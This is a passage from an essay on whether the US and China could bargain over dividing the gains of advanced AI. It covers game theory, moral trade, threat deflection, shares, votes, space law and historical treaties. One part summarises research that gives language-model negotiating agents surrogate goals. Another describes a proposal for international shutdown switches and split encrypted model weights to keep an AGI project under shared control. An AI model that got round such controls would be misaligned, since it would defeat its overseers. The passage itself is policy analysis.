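Moorhouse's two powers agree on the odds, but real rivals may not. In the 100-unit example, two overconfident powers might find no division that satisfied both. Logarithmic values leave much more room for overconfidence than the square-root values in that example. Each power could put its own chance of winning at 92 percent and still prefer half of the 10,000 units to racing. If each put its chance at 95 percent, each would want at least 6,310 units, so no division could satisfy both.

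Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks how rational states could disagree so much about who would win a war. Harsanyi held that two rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate, so disagreement between rational states has to come from private information. If the states shared that information, they would find bargains that both preferred to fighting. But each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and may also have reasons to hide its strength if revealing it would make it vulnerable. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any state builds it, though it attributes this risk more to promises that nobody can trust than to secrecy. Secrecy could be a particular problem in AI, because showing a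 rival how a system works may help the rival to build one.

Fearon also acknowledges that analysts with the same facts may disagree because the world is complicated. This may be the most likely explanation here, though he does not consider it fully rational. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, and experts with the same evidence disagree widely about how fast one would be.

*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) shows how hidden strength can lead to war even when a peaceful settlement exists. In its model, one state makes a single offer to a rival that might be strong or weak. Suppose a strong rival would win a war 80 percent of the time and a weak one 40 percent, and each side's losses from war equal a tenth of the prize. A strong rival will then accept no less than 70 percent of the prize, while a weak one will accept 30. The state making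 the offer does better offering 30 percent unless it thinks the chance of a strong rival is above two thirds. If it offers 30 and the rival is strong, they fight. War happens in this model only when both sides are optimistic. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay had argued in 2007 that mutual optimism could not cause war between rational states. Slantchev and Tarar reply that Fey and Ramsay's models let one side impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight.

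The same gamble is much less tempting with Moorhouse's numbers. Suppose the United States does not know whether China's chance of winning is 20 percent or 50 percent. China would accept about 6 units in the first case and 100 in the second. The United States loses almost nothing by offering 100, so it would risk offering 6 only if it thought the probability of the second case was below about 0.2 percent. Uncertainty about a rival's strength is more likely to prevent a bargain when the parties' values are closer to linear, because they then lose more with each unit they concede.

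Optimism about the negotiation itself is a more serious problem. In Yildiz (2004), *Waiting to Persuade*, two bargainers disagree about their bargaining power but expect to learn more as they go. Each thinks events will prove it right and the other will then accept its terms, so both wait. They settle when learning has slowed so much that it is no longer worth waiting for the other side to change its mind. Optimists who learn little settle at once, so optimism leads to long delays only when the bargainers also expect to learn.

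Each new AI model is evidence about who is ahead. Suppose a year of results will show that one power has an 80 percent chance of winning, and each power is 80 percent sure that it will be the one. If both expect to settle at the Nash solution next year, waiting is worth about 6,060 units to each. Both will therefore turn down an even split worth 5,000 units today, even though racing without a deal is worth only 525. This is the main challenge to Moorhouse's timing result, which assumes that neither side expects the shared estimate to move in its favour.

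Bargainers often settle at the last minute, and in the models reviewed by Yildiz (2011), optimistic bargainers also wait until just before a deadline. Rivals in an AI race might not know when their deadline is. If an intelligence explosion gave one of them a decisive lead sooner than expected, the time for bargaining would end before either had planned to compromise.

Disagreement can also make a deal easier. OscarD, another commenter on Moorhouse's forum post, suggested that the United States and China could build a joint superintelligence and agree on a process of moral reflection for it to follow. Each government presumably believes that honest reflection would support its own system, so both could expect to benefit, even though they can't both be right. OscarD concedes that the proposal is far outside what politicians would now consider.

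### Who is bargaining, and whether China expects to lose

Moorhouse's model, like that of Roussel and colleagues, treats each country as a single actor. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) does the same. Fearon also makes this simplification but warns that leaders can gain from wars in which soldiers and citizens bear the losses.

Companies also influence whether a government would accept a division. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Palantir won Defense Department contracts worth up to $10 billion while the idea of a race was taking hold, and that Scale AI received a $249 million deal in 2022. A settlement that calmed the race might be good for Americans in general but bad for a firm that sells the government tools for winning it.

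The favourite also has reasons to think its position will improve. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has argued in an essay on AI leadership in 2028 that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. To do so, they would have to close gaps in export controls and stop Chinese developers from copying the abilities of American models. Anthropic says such a lead would also help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. But a government that expects its lead to grow has a reason to put off talks about dividing the future.

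Many arguments for a deal assume that China would see itself falling behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, doubts this. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, electricity production, industrial robots and many other technologies. The American lead might narrow or be too short for dominance, and even if it were long enough, Chinese leaders might not recognise the danger. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, gives another reason for Chinese confidence: American restrictions since 1989 have failed to slow the country's scientific and technological progress.

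In Moorhouse's model, China could be confident of winning and still accept a deal. If it put its chances at 90 percent, it would accept anything above 3,981 units. A deal is harder to reach if Chinese leaders do not believe that anyone will win outright. If they expect each country to end up with about half of the resources without a treaty, they would accept nothing less than half, and would see little reason to let inspectors into their data centres to get it.

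A reply to the critique from the AI Futures Project accepts that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, or if it did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. The reply adds that the United States might then want a deal more, since the side falling behind generally has more to gain from one.

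## Moral trade between powers with different values, and the danger of threats

In most of the examples so far, both powers wanted the same resources, so every unit one power got was lost to the other. They gained from a deal because it spared them a gamble or a catastrophe. Powers that want different things can also gain by trading what they care about less for what they care about more. This works even if both have linear values and racing destroys nothing.

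### Trade between moral views

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two friends who disagree about what matters most. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1 percent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice they wouldn't have made otherwise, and each thinks the world is better for it. Ord defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views".

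Direct opponents can trade too. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and her colleague Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The two gifts would mostly cancel out, so both would do better to send the money to Oxfam, a charity they both like. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the pair of gifts as worth only $500 to their own cause. Each should then prefer giving $2,000 to Oxfam if a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar given to their own campaign. Rival powers that spend heavily to offset each other's weapons might gain in the same way.

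Tomasik applies similar reasoning to the race between deep ecologists and animal welfarists, in which both sides preferred a compromise to an even chance of total victory. He draws the possible compromises as a curve. If the welfarists get w points out of 100, the ecologists get 100 − w²/100. The first 10 points for the welfarists lower the ecologists' score by only 1 point, while the last 10 lower it by 19.

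At even odds, the Nash bargaining solution gives the welfarists about 61 and the ecologists about 63, compared with 50 each from racing. If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, they get about 88 and the welfarists about 34, so both still do better than the 80 and 20 they could expect from racing. The gains disappear if both sides have linear values and nothing that serves one is useful to the other.

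### Earth for one power, distant galaxies for the other

Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* describes a deal in which environmentalists keep Earth while utilitarians, who want to spread joy as widely as possible, settle distant galaxies. Two rival states could make a similar deal. Suppose power A cares mostly about Earth and its own citizens, while power B mostly wants to settle as much of distant space as it can. Each divides 100 points of value among four parts of the future, and half of any part is worth half as much as the whole part. The example ignores other countries.

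| Part of the future | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A's territory and people | 60 | 0 |
| B's territory and people | 0 | 20 |
| The rest of the Solar System | 30 | 5 |
| Everything beyond the Solar System | 10 | 75 |

An even race for everything is worth 50 points to each power, and so is an even split of every row. The powers could instead each keep their own territory, with A getting the rest of the Solar System and B getting everything beyond it. A would then have 90 points and B would have 95. Both prefer this to racing as long as A's chance of winning is between 5 and 90 percent. Even a power that would probably lose the race could get most of what it wants, because its rival mainly wants something else. But the weaker power might have to accept less. If A had a 10 percent chance of winning, the Nash solution would give it a sixth of the rest of the Solar System, for a total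 of 65 points.

The two powers don't need different ideals to gain from such a deal. Ord says two people have different moral views if each believes in putting their own family first, because they care about different families. Governments that put their own citizens first differ in the same way. If both powers had A's priorities, each could keep its own territory and half of everything else, and have 80 points. If both had B's priorities, the same division would give them only 60 each, because they would mostly want the same distant galaxies.

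Sometimes one resource can serve both sides. Tomasik imagines one faction that wants to make paperclips and another that wants to make staples. If the staples can be designed to hold paperclips, the staple makers can offer to include paperclips in return for a larger share of the metal. Similarly, a society could be both very happy and very wise, which might satisfy people who care only about one or the other.

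According to Ord, such a deal requires two kinds of trust. Each side has to know that the other is keeping its promises, which inspections can help with. Each also has to know what the other would have done without the deal. Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway. In the two-power example, B could pretend to want the rest of the Solar System badly so that A would offer more for it, and inspectors could not easily check what B would otherwise have done.

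Some concessions may be impossible to buy. Tomasik points to research on sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money, and says that offering money can make them less willing to compromise. Disputes over holy places are one example, and Iran's nuclear programme may be another. People are more willing to give up one sacred value in return for another, so a government that wouldn't accept limits on its territory in exchange for a few more galaxies might accept them if a rival conceded something equally important.

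The gains from trade between two powers are also limited. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that trade can at most double what two equally rich parties with linear values get. Without trade, each uses half of the resources for its own aims, while the best possible trade would make all of the resources serve both sets of aims almost perfectly. A party with a tenth of the resources could gain up to tenfold, but its richer partner could gain no more than 11 percent. For a hundredfold gain, 100 equally rich parties would have to find a use of resources that was nearly ideal for all of them, and Forethought doubts that one would usually exist.

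### Compromise as a route to a very good future

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that moral trade is the most likely way to reach a future nearly as good as possible. They believe only a narrow range of futures would be that good. A civilisation could be rich and peaceful and still lose most of the possible value through one moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds.

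They consider two other routes to a near-ideal future and think both are unlikely. In the first, most people come to hold the correct moral view and act on it. But if there is an objective moral truth, people may find it so strange that they ignore it. If there isn't one, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach the same conclusions. In the second, people reach a near-ideal future without aiming for it, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

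Compromise requires much less agreement. It could work if a minority with perhaps only a millionth of the world's power reached the right view and traded for what it cared about. For example, if most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds, but improving it took few resources, the minority who did care could trade with the others to improve it.

This requires power to be spread widely enough that somebody with the right view has something to trade. As Forethought notes in its paper on early agreements, a future divided between two powers is better in this respect than one with a single ruler. But two governments could still leave most moral views unrepresented. The parties also need contracts they can rely on. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to help with this, which is much more plausible for traders under a common legal system than for rival states. It also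 requires that majorities not ban things that minorities value highly, as most rich countries do with psychedelic drugs.

Another condition is that the parties do not all have linear values that compete for the same resources. This could become harder to meet as people grow wealthier, because enormously rich people will already have bought most of the things that bring them diminishing returns, and their remaining wants may be close to linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a bargain struck today could give such people most of what they want with few resources, but that the same bargain could not do so after they had become rich. This is a reason to negotiate early even if everyone already knows who would win a race.

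MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 percent, partly because of the prospects for trade. These figures are personal judgements, and they depend heavily on the claim that good futures are a narrow target. Someone who thought that any free and prosperous civilisation was close to ideal would give a much higher figure and see less need for moral trade.

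### Moral public goods

Trade can bring much larger gains when many parties share an aim that none cares about very much. Forethought uses the term "moral public goods" for things that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries or an end to factory farming.

In its main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill their galaxies with copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations. Acting alone, they all choose copies. If they all chose civilisations instead, each would get a million galaxies worth a thousandth as much apiece, and would be a thousand times better off.

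More generally, suppose there are N equally rich parties, and each values the shared good m times as much as its private one. If they all switch from funding their private goods to funding the shared one, each gets N × m times as much value as before. Two governments would therefore both gain from switching only if each valued the shared good more than half as much as its own projects.

Even then, each would be tempted to let the other fund the shared good alone, which economists call free-riding. Suppose m is 0.8 and each power gets a value of 1 if both fund only their own projects. If both fund the shared good, each gets 1.6. If only one does, it gets 0.8 and the other gets 1.8. Each power does better by funding only its own projects, whatever the other does, so both may end up with 1.

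Two powers could avoid this by agreeing that neither contributes unless both do, if they could check on each other. With a million parties, such an agreement fails if even one refuses. If it needs only 90 percent of them, each can refuse and hope that enough others sign. Parties might even change their own values to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would expect them to contribute. Forethought has not found a voluntary scheme that reliably solves these problems. It favours spreading power widely and having governments fund shared goods through taxes.

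Dividing the future between two rulers would do little to increase spending on a shared good. In Forethought's example, people value copies of themselves 5 billion times as much as the shared good. A single ruler with $100 trillion spends nothing on it. Ten billion people with equal shares of the same money also spend nothing if they cannot coordinate, but they spend $99 trillion if they can. Two rulers who coordinated perfectly would still spend nothing, because coordination would only double the effect of each dollar, which is far too little to change their decision.

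The result depends on people's preferences. Many people today seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does. If they continued to do so, coordination would make no difference.

### How threats can undo the gains

A power that can bind itself to keep a promise may also be able to bind itself to carry out a threat. In a trade, each side offers something the other wants, whereas in the threats that most worry Moorhouse and MacAskill, one side commits to doing something the other finds terrible unless it gets what it demands.

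Suppose A and B have made the deal in the example, so A has 90 points and B has 95. B could use 1 percent of distant space to run simulations of A's citizens in pain, which would lower B's own score by 0.75 points. A rates this at minus 40. B promises not to do it if A hands over the rest of the Solar System. If A gives in, it falls to 60 points and B rises to 100. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, A falls to 50, the score it could have expected from an even race. If A rated the simulations at minus 60, the same outcome would leave it with 30, and it would have done better to race.

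Carrying out threats could do enormous damage even if it used few resources. A note in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, gives an example in which 1 percent of all resources go into carrying out threats. If bad things matter as much as good ones, the future loses 2 percent of its value, since 1 percent of the resources produce something bad instead of something good. If the same resources can produce 100 times as much bad as good, the future has negative value overall. People who care most about preventing suffering have the most to fear from this. A coalition formed to fund a shared good could also be an easy target, because its members may all dislike the same thing.

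Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, and could gradually lose their resources to people who are more willing. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied the problem in depth. Researchers have published little about it, partly because they worry that discussing threats could encourage people to make them.

### Refusing, banning or deflecting threats

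The simplest response is never to give in. If A could convince B that it would always refuse, B would have no reason to threaten it. But B might not believe A, or might have committed itself before hearing of A's policy. In the example, A loses 30 points if it gives in, and 40 if it refuses and B carries out the threat. Once threatened, A does better by refusing only if the chance that B will follow through is below 75 percent. Giving in might also invite further demands, which would make refusal more attractive. But if both sides commit themselves never to back down, B will carry out the threat, which is the worst outcome for A.

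Another response is to ban extortion. Many legal systems already punish threats of violence and treat contracts signed under duress as a special case. Forethought notes that they still permit some threats that could destroy a great deal of value, which suggests that extortion is hard to distinguish from ordinary trade. Asking to be paid to stop doing something legal can be either, depending on why the person started. Ord's example is someone who starts eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. Ord thinks such problems would limit themselves, because people would stop making offers if the offers made things worse. This is less reassuring when the person making the threat also proposes the terms.

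Two great powers would have no court above them to decide such cases. They could agree to ban certain acts, whatever the motive. It would be easier to judge whether a power had simulated people in pain than whether it had done so for leverage. However, each power would have to accept limits on what it did within its own share, and let the other check that it kept to them.

A third approach is to accept that threats will happen and try to make them less harmful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers players who delegate their decisions to computer programs. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the programs that leaves no player worse off, whichever programs they would otherwise have used, and makes at least one player better off in some cases. One way to do this is to add a step where programs heading for a bad outcome switch to one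 that is better for every player. The players don't have to agree first on who deserves what.

One proposed safe Pareto improvement is to give an AI negotiator a surrogate goal, an extra goal designed to attract threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business owner whose rival threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertising unless the owner leaves the market. The owner instructs an AI agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertising. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, the owner loses nothing.

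In the two-power example, A could give its negotiating AI an equally strong aversion to B filling that 1 percent of distant space with rubble. If B switched to this threat and A refused, A would keep its 90 points instead of falling to 50. But if A gave in, it would still lose the rest of the Solar System. Surrogate goals protect against the damage from carried-out threats but leave the threatener's bargaining power intact. This is also their main attraction compared with a policy of never giving in, because the threatener loses nothing and so has less reason to object.

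Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea on language models in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same amount. Simply telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Extra training and a three-prompt method both worked much better. In the three-prompt method, the model first checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to a prompt that doesn't mention surrogate goals. This method also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour.

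The models could only give in or refuse, and the training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. The results are encouraging about building such an agent but provide little evidence about whether a rival would trust it. B would have to believe that A's AI really cared about the rubble as much as the simulated citizens, even though A did not. Otherwise B would keep making the original threat. B might do so even if it believed this, because an AI that cares equally about both gives B no reason to prefer the harmless threat. A could make its AI less likely to give in to the original threat, but if B failed to understand the arrangement, this would increase the risk of the outcome A was trying to prevent.

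## What could be divided: space, ownership, votes and growth

A treaty that gave one power the rest of the Solar System and the other the distant galaxies would have to define each part in units that both sides could measure. Each side would also need to be able to see what the other was using and protect its own part. Space, company shares, votes and limits on growth differ a lot in how well they meet these conditions.

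### Sunlight and regions of space

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and people currently use about 2 × 10^13. A billionth of the Sun's output would be nearly 20,000 times what humanity uses. A treaty could divide sunlight by direction, giving each power the light that passes through its part of an imaginary sphere around the Sun. But collectors would move from one part to another as they orbited, and those close to the Sun would shade those further out. Limiting the number of watts each side may collect would be simpler. Large-scale cheating would be hard to hide, because nearly all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat, which telescopes can detect from across the Solar System. Protecting the collectors would be harder than detecting cheating, since they would be huge, thin and exposed.

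Regions of distant space are easy to define. A plane through the Sun would give each power half the sky and about half of the distant galaxies, because matter is spread evenly on the largest scales. If the plane also ran through the centre of the Milky Way at right angles to its disc, it would split the nearby stars about evenly too. One power could choose the plane and the other could choose a side. The boundary would be hard to police, because light takes 2.5 million years to arrive from Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, and news of a breach there would come millions of years too late. The two powers would have to inspect each other's spacecraft before launch and trust that the craft would stay on their own side.

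### Shares in an AI company

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that people and governments worldwide should be able to buy shares in the companies building artificial general intelligence (AGI). In one version, a single American company builds AGI, and even rivals of the United States may invest in it, up to an illustrative limit of 20 percent for any one country. In another, several companies are building it, and a cautious investor could buy shares in every likely winner.

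Shares are easy to count and have a market price, though a government could hide part of its holding behind other investors. A right to profits need not bring much control. Bostrom's example has three classes of stock, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. Suppose 90 percent of the shares carry one vote, 9 percent carry ten and 1 percent carry 1,000. A country that owned 20 percent of the shares, all from the one-vote class, would get 20 percent of the profits but 1.7 percent of the votes.

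The greatest danger to foreign shareholders is that the host government might seize the company or tax away its profits. Bostrom suggests treaties against this, and hopes that rich and influential shareholders in the host country would resist it. The company could also put some of its data centres abroad. Several countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while enough of these countries kept sending signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold theirs to shut them down.

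The United States and China could also buy shares in each other's companies. Suppose each owned a fifth of the other's leading company, and the winning company's profits were the whole prize. The winner would have 80 units and the loser 20. In the safety model of Armstrong and colleagues, with the same settings as before, this split reduces the risk of disaster from 75 percent to 50 percent if both sides have square-root values, and to 67 percent if they have linear values.

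That probably exaggerates the benefit, because a state that won the race would gain much more than profits. Bostrom accepts that owning shares would not be enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects, though it might make them hurry less. The American government could still withhold the best systems from foreign customers, and dividends would not protect China from an army that used those systems.

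Bostrom also argues that this ownership would be less unequal than a project run by the American government. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Bostrom puts it at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, and at 0.96 for a project in which all Americans had an equal stake and nobody else had any.

### Votes in an international project

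In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes dividing control of such a project among governments and includes a draft treaty. His model is Intelsat, an organisation that built a worldwide satellite network and gave its member states votes in proportion to their investment. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside it.

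The United States would have 52 percent of the votes. The other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that followed the rules on training, half divided equally and half by population. Investors could buy the remaining 23 percent, though companies would get no votes. China would not be a founder but could join.

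A country's share of the votes can be very different from its share of the power. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, which the United States would have on its own. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what limits to put on its goals, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Together the founders would have 67 percent of the votes, just enough to pass a major decision. Even if China bought every share on sale and won over every other country outside the founding group, it could not block anything the founders all wanted. The United States could block a major decision by itself, and so could any four of the nine founders.

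The project would defend these voting rights by making it hard for the United States to take over. Half of the computing power would be outside the country, and the leaders of all the founding members would have switches to shut down the data centres. The developers would encrypt the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, and give each founder a part. Decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States might well refuse to let other countries switch off its data centres, so MacAskill also mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips. He expects many of the details to be wrong, but thinks a concrete plan could be useful if political opinion changed suddenly.

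Votes would be harder to divide in a body with only two members. Under majority rule, a side with 51 percent of the votes has complete control, while an even split gives both sides a veto. According to one critique, the AI Futures Project's plan describes how the two powers would monitor each other but not how they would make decisions together. One commenter on the plan doubts that other democracies would get much say, because China would object to the possibility of being outvoted.

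### Limits on growth

A treaty could also divide growth by limiting how much computing power or how many robots each side may add, as *AI 2040* proposes. Chips are easier to limit than algorithms because a few firms make the most advanced chips in large, visible factories, while people can copy algorithms in seconds. Robots are harder to define, and the two sides might disagree about whether a self-driving lorry counts as one.

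The form of a growth limit matters as much as its size. Suppose the United States starts with three units of computing power and China with one. If both may quadruple their stock each year, they will have 48 and 16 units after two years. The ratio will be the same, but the gap will have grown from 2 units to 32. If each may instead add 10 units a year, they will have 23 and 21. Washington would prefer equal percentages for chips, and Beijing would prefer them for industrial robots, where China is ahead.

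### Rules for setting the shares

Once the two powers agreed on what to divide, they would need a rule for setting the shares. Bostrom notes that the United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's population and 26 percent of its economic output. China has about 17 percent of each. The figures below show how the two would divide 100 units under different rules if they left nothing for anyone else.

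| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 |
| Population | 20 | 80 |
| Economic output at market exchange rates | 60 | 40 |
| Economic output adjusted for local prices | 43 | 57 |
| Odds of winning, if the US has an 80% chance | 80 | 20 |

The American share ranges from 20 to 80 units. Even if the split is based only on economic output, which side should get more depends on whether output is adjusted for local prices.

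Whether these differences would prevent a deal depends on how the two sides value resources. In Moorhouse's model, with 10,000 units and logarithmic values, the United States would accept the population rule if its chance of winning was below about 82 percent. With square-root values, that threshold falls to 44 percent. A population rule is at least easy to defend as fair to individuals.

Dividing by present power gives each side something closer to what it could get without a deal, but it also gives both a reason to increase their power before signing. If shares depended on how many chips each side had on a certain day, both would buy as many as they could before then. Shares based on the odds of winning are closest to what bargaining theory predicts, but nobody can observe the odds. Equal shares avoid arguments about how to measure power or odds, and might be easiest for two proud governments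 to explain at home.

An auction could decide who gets which resources. In the earlier example, power A cared mainly about Earth and the Solar System, while B mostly wanted distant space. Suppose each keeps its own territory and gets 100 points to bid for the rest. A would spend all its points on the Solar System, and B would spend all of its points on everything beyond it. At market-clearing prices, this stays true unless A has more than three times as many points as B, or B has more than 15 times as many as A. So the initial shares may matter little when the two sides want different things. If both wanted the same galaxies, they would get them in proportion to their points, so they would again argue over how many points each should have.

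Auctions can also raise money for people outside the bargain. According to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments in the AI 2040 scenario would auction permits for computing power and robots and use the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend.

### What space law allows in 2026

A treaty dividing up space would conflict with existing law. Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty (1967), no country may appropriate any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or "by any other means". The United States and China are both parties to the treaty. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon*, Colombia nevertheless maintains that it owns a segment of the geostationary orbit, in which satellites stay above one point on the equator. France objected to Colombia's interpretation in January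 2025, according to a UK government list of declarations on the Outer Space Treaty.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further by making the natural resources of the Moon and the rest of the Solar System beyond Earth the common heritage of humanity, and by requiring its members to set up a system for sharing the benefits once mining becomes feasible. The agreement came into force only in 1984, when a fifth country ratified it, as Space Hubs Africa's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* recounts. The United States, China and Russia never joined. Saudi Arabia gave notice that it would leave in January 2024, according to Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*.

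The Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles for civil space exploration that the United States and seven other countries introduced in 2020, are much more popular. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on October 19, 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*), but China has not signed. Signatories affirm that extracting resources from the Moon or an asteroid does not in itself count as national appropriation. On this view, a company may own the ice it digs out of a crater even though no country may own the crater itself.

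A working group of the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space is trying to draft principles for the use of space resources that everyone can accept. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) repeats the ban on national appropriation and lists the American position on extraction among the provisions on which members had no common understanding. Members still had no common understanding on that position in October 2025, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) reports that members also disagreed about how to share benefits and what role private companies should have.

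Text still under negotiation would exclude satellite orbits and solar energy from the definition of space resources, although solar energy would matter most. Under another proposed provision, states should avoid destroying celestial bodies. This could rule out collecting most of the Sun's light, since building enough collectors might require dismantling a planet.

As of April 2026, the group planned to circulate a combined draft by early September and reach consensus by 2027, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*. At another meeting of the session, the American delegate said no further binding agreements were needed. Greece suggested learning from the international systems for managing the seabed, radio frequencies and Antarctica.

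The full committee has 110 members and decides everything by consensus. In June, it failed to adopt a report of its own meeting, according to *COPUOS at a turning point* (Martinez, 2026). One dispute was over an American proposal to replace "developing countries" with "countries in special situations". Given such disagreements, the committee is unlikely to approve giving two of its members half of space each.

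The United States and China could leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice, but many lawyers think the ban on appropriation in Article II now binds all states as customary law. They could also try to amend the treaty, though an amendment would bind only the countries that accepted it. Or each power could promise the other to limit how much sunlight it collects, or to keep its probes out of a certain part of the sky. Such promises would be easier to reconcile with Article II because neither side would be claiming to own anything. But every other country would keep its right to explore and use the same regions, so the two powers would have no lawful way to keep newcomers out.

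### Tordesillas, Washington and Antarctica

In the Treaty of Tordesillas (1494), Spain and Portugal tried to divide the world outside Europe. They drew a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Spain would get the lands to the west and Portugal those to the east. Sailors could not measure longitude accurately until the eighteenth century, so nobody knew exactly where the line ran. Portuguese settlers pushed far west of it in Brazil. On the other side of the globe, the two kingdoms quarrelled over the Moluccas, the islands where cloves grew, until Spain sold its claim in 1529 for 350,000 ducats.

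France, England and the Netherlands had not agreed to the treaty, and they founded colonies wherever they could. But it did help Spain and Portugal avoid fighting each other, which was its main purpose. An American-Chinese division of space would face the same problem with outsiders if other countries or companies could launch their own probes, though its boundary would be much easier to draw accurately.

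The Washington Naval Treaty (1922) divided military strength. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan could have 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy got 175,000 tons each. These ships took years to build and were hard to hide, so the limits worked reasonably well without inspectors. Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers knew from its messages that it would accept 60. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made a smaller fleet less risky for Japan.

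The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed in cruisers until they signed another treaty in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. A limit on chips would have similar weaknesses. Developers could put more effort into algorithms, which the limit would not cover, and a side that thought it deserved more chips could leave.

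In the Antarctic Treaty (1959), twelve countries set aside the question of how to divide the continent, which they could not agree on. Seven of them had claimed territory there, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlapped. The treaty neither recognises nor cancels these claims, and nothing a country does while the treaty is in force can strengthen its claim. The treaty bans new claims and military bases, and lets its leading members inspect each other's stations at any time. Since 1991, 30 years after the treaty took effect, any of those members has been able to call a conference to review how it is working, but none has done so.

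Freezing claims may suit space better than dividing it, at least while few people know what they would want there. But the countries that froze their Antarctic claims gave up little by waiting, because the continent had no known resources that anyone could profitably extract. In an AI race, a review after 30 years would come too late if one side had already become supreme. A freeze would therefore have to cover the launch of self-replicating probes, and probably AI development too.

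### What resists division

Two powers cannot both be militarily supreme, and some other stakes also seem impossible to split, such as who makes the rules for everyone or which government is the rightful ruler of Taiwan. Fearon doubts that such indivisible stakes often explain why rational states go to war, because states can usually link one issue to another or compensate the side that gives way. Spain, for example, sold its claim to the Moluccas. States could also take turns or draw lots. When states cannot compromise, Fearon thinks the cause is often domestic politics rather than the nature of the stakes.

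Ambiguity can also help rivals reach a deal. MacAskill's proposal leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. Taiwan could still invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses in some international organisations, so neither side would have to give up its position on sovereignty.

In principle, one power could give the other a larger share of resources in exchange for accepting its military supremacy. Suppose two powers divide 10,000 units and value them logarithmically, and each thinks being supreme is as good as having ten times the resources. If each took half and neither was supreme, both would have a utility of 3.70. If one became supreme but took only 909 units, leaving 9,091 for the other, both would have a utility of 3.96. The extra resources make up for the loss of rank only if the weaker power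 can keep them, and the stronger one could later take back all 9,091 units.

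## Why a future winner's promise is hard to believe

The commitment problem is the most serious objection to dividing the future in advance. Both powers might sincerely want the deal when they sign it and still know that the winner would gain by breaking it later.

### Why deals fail when both sides want them

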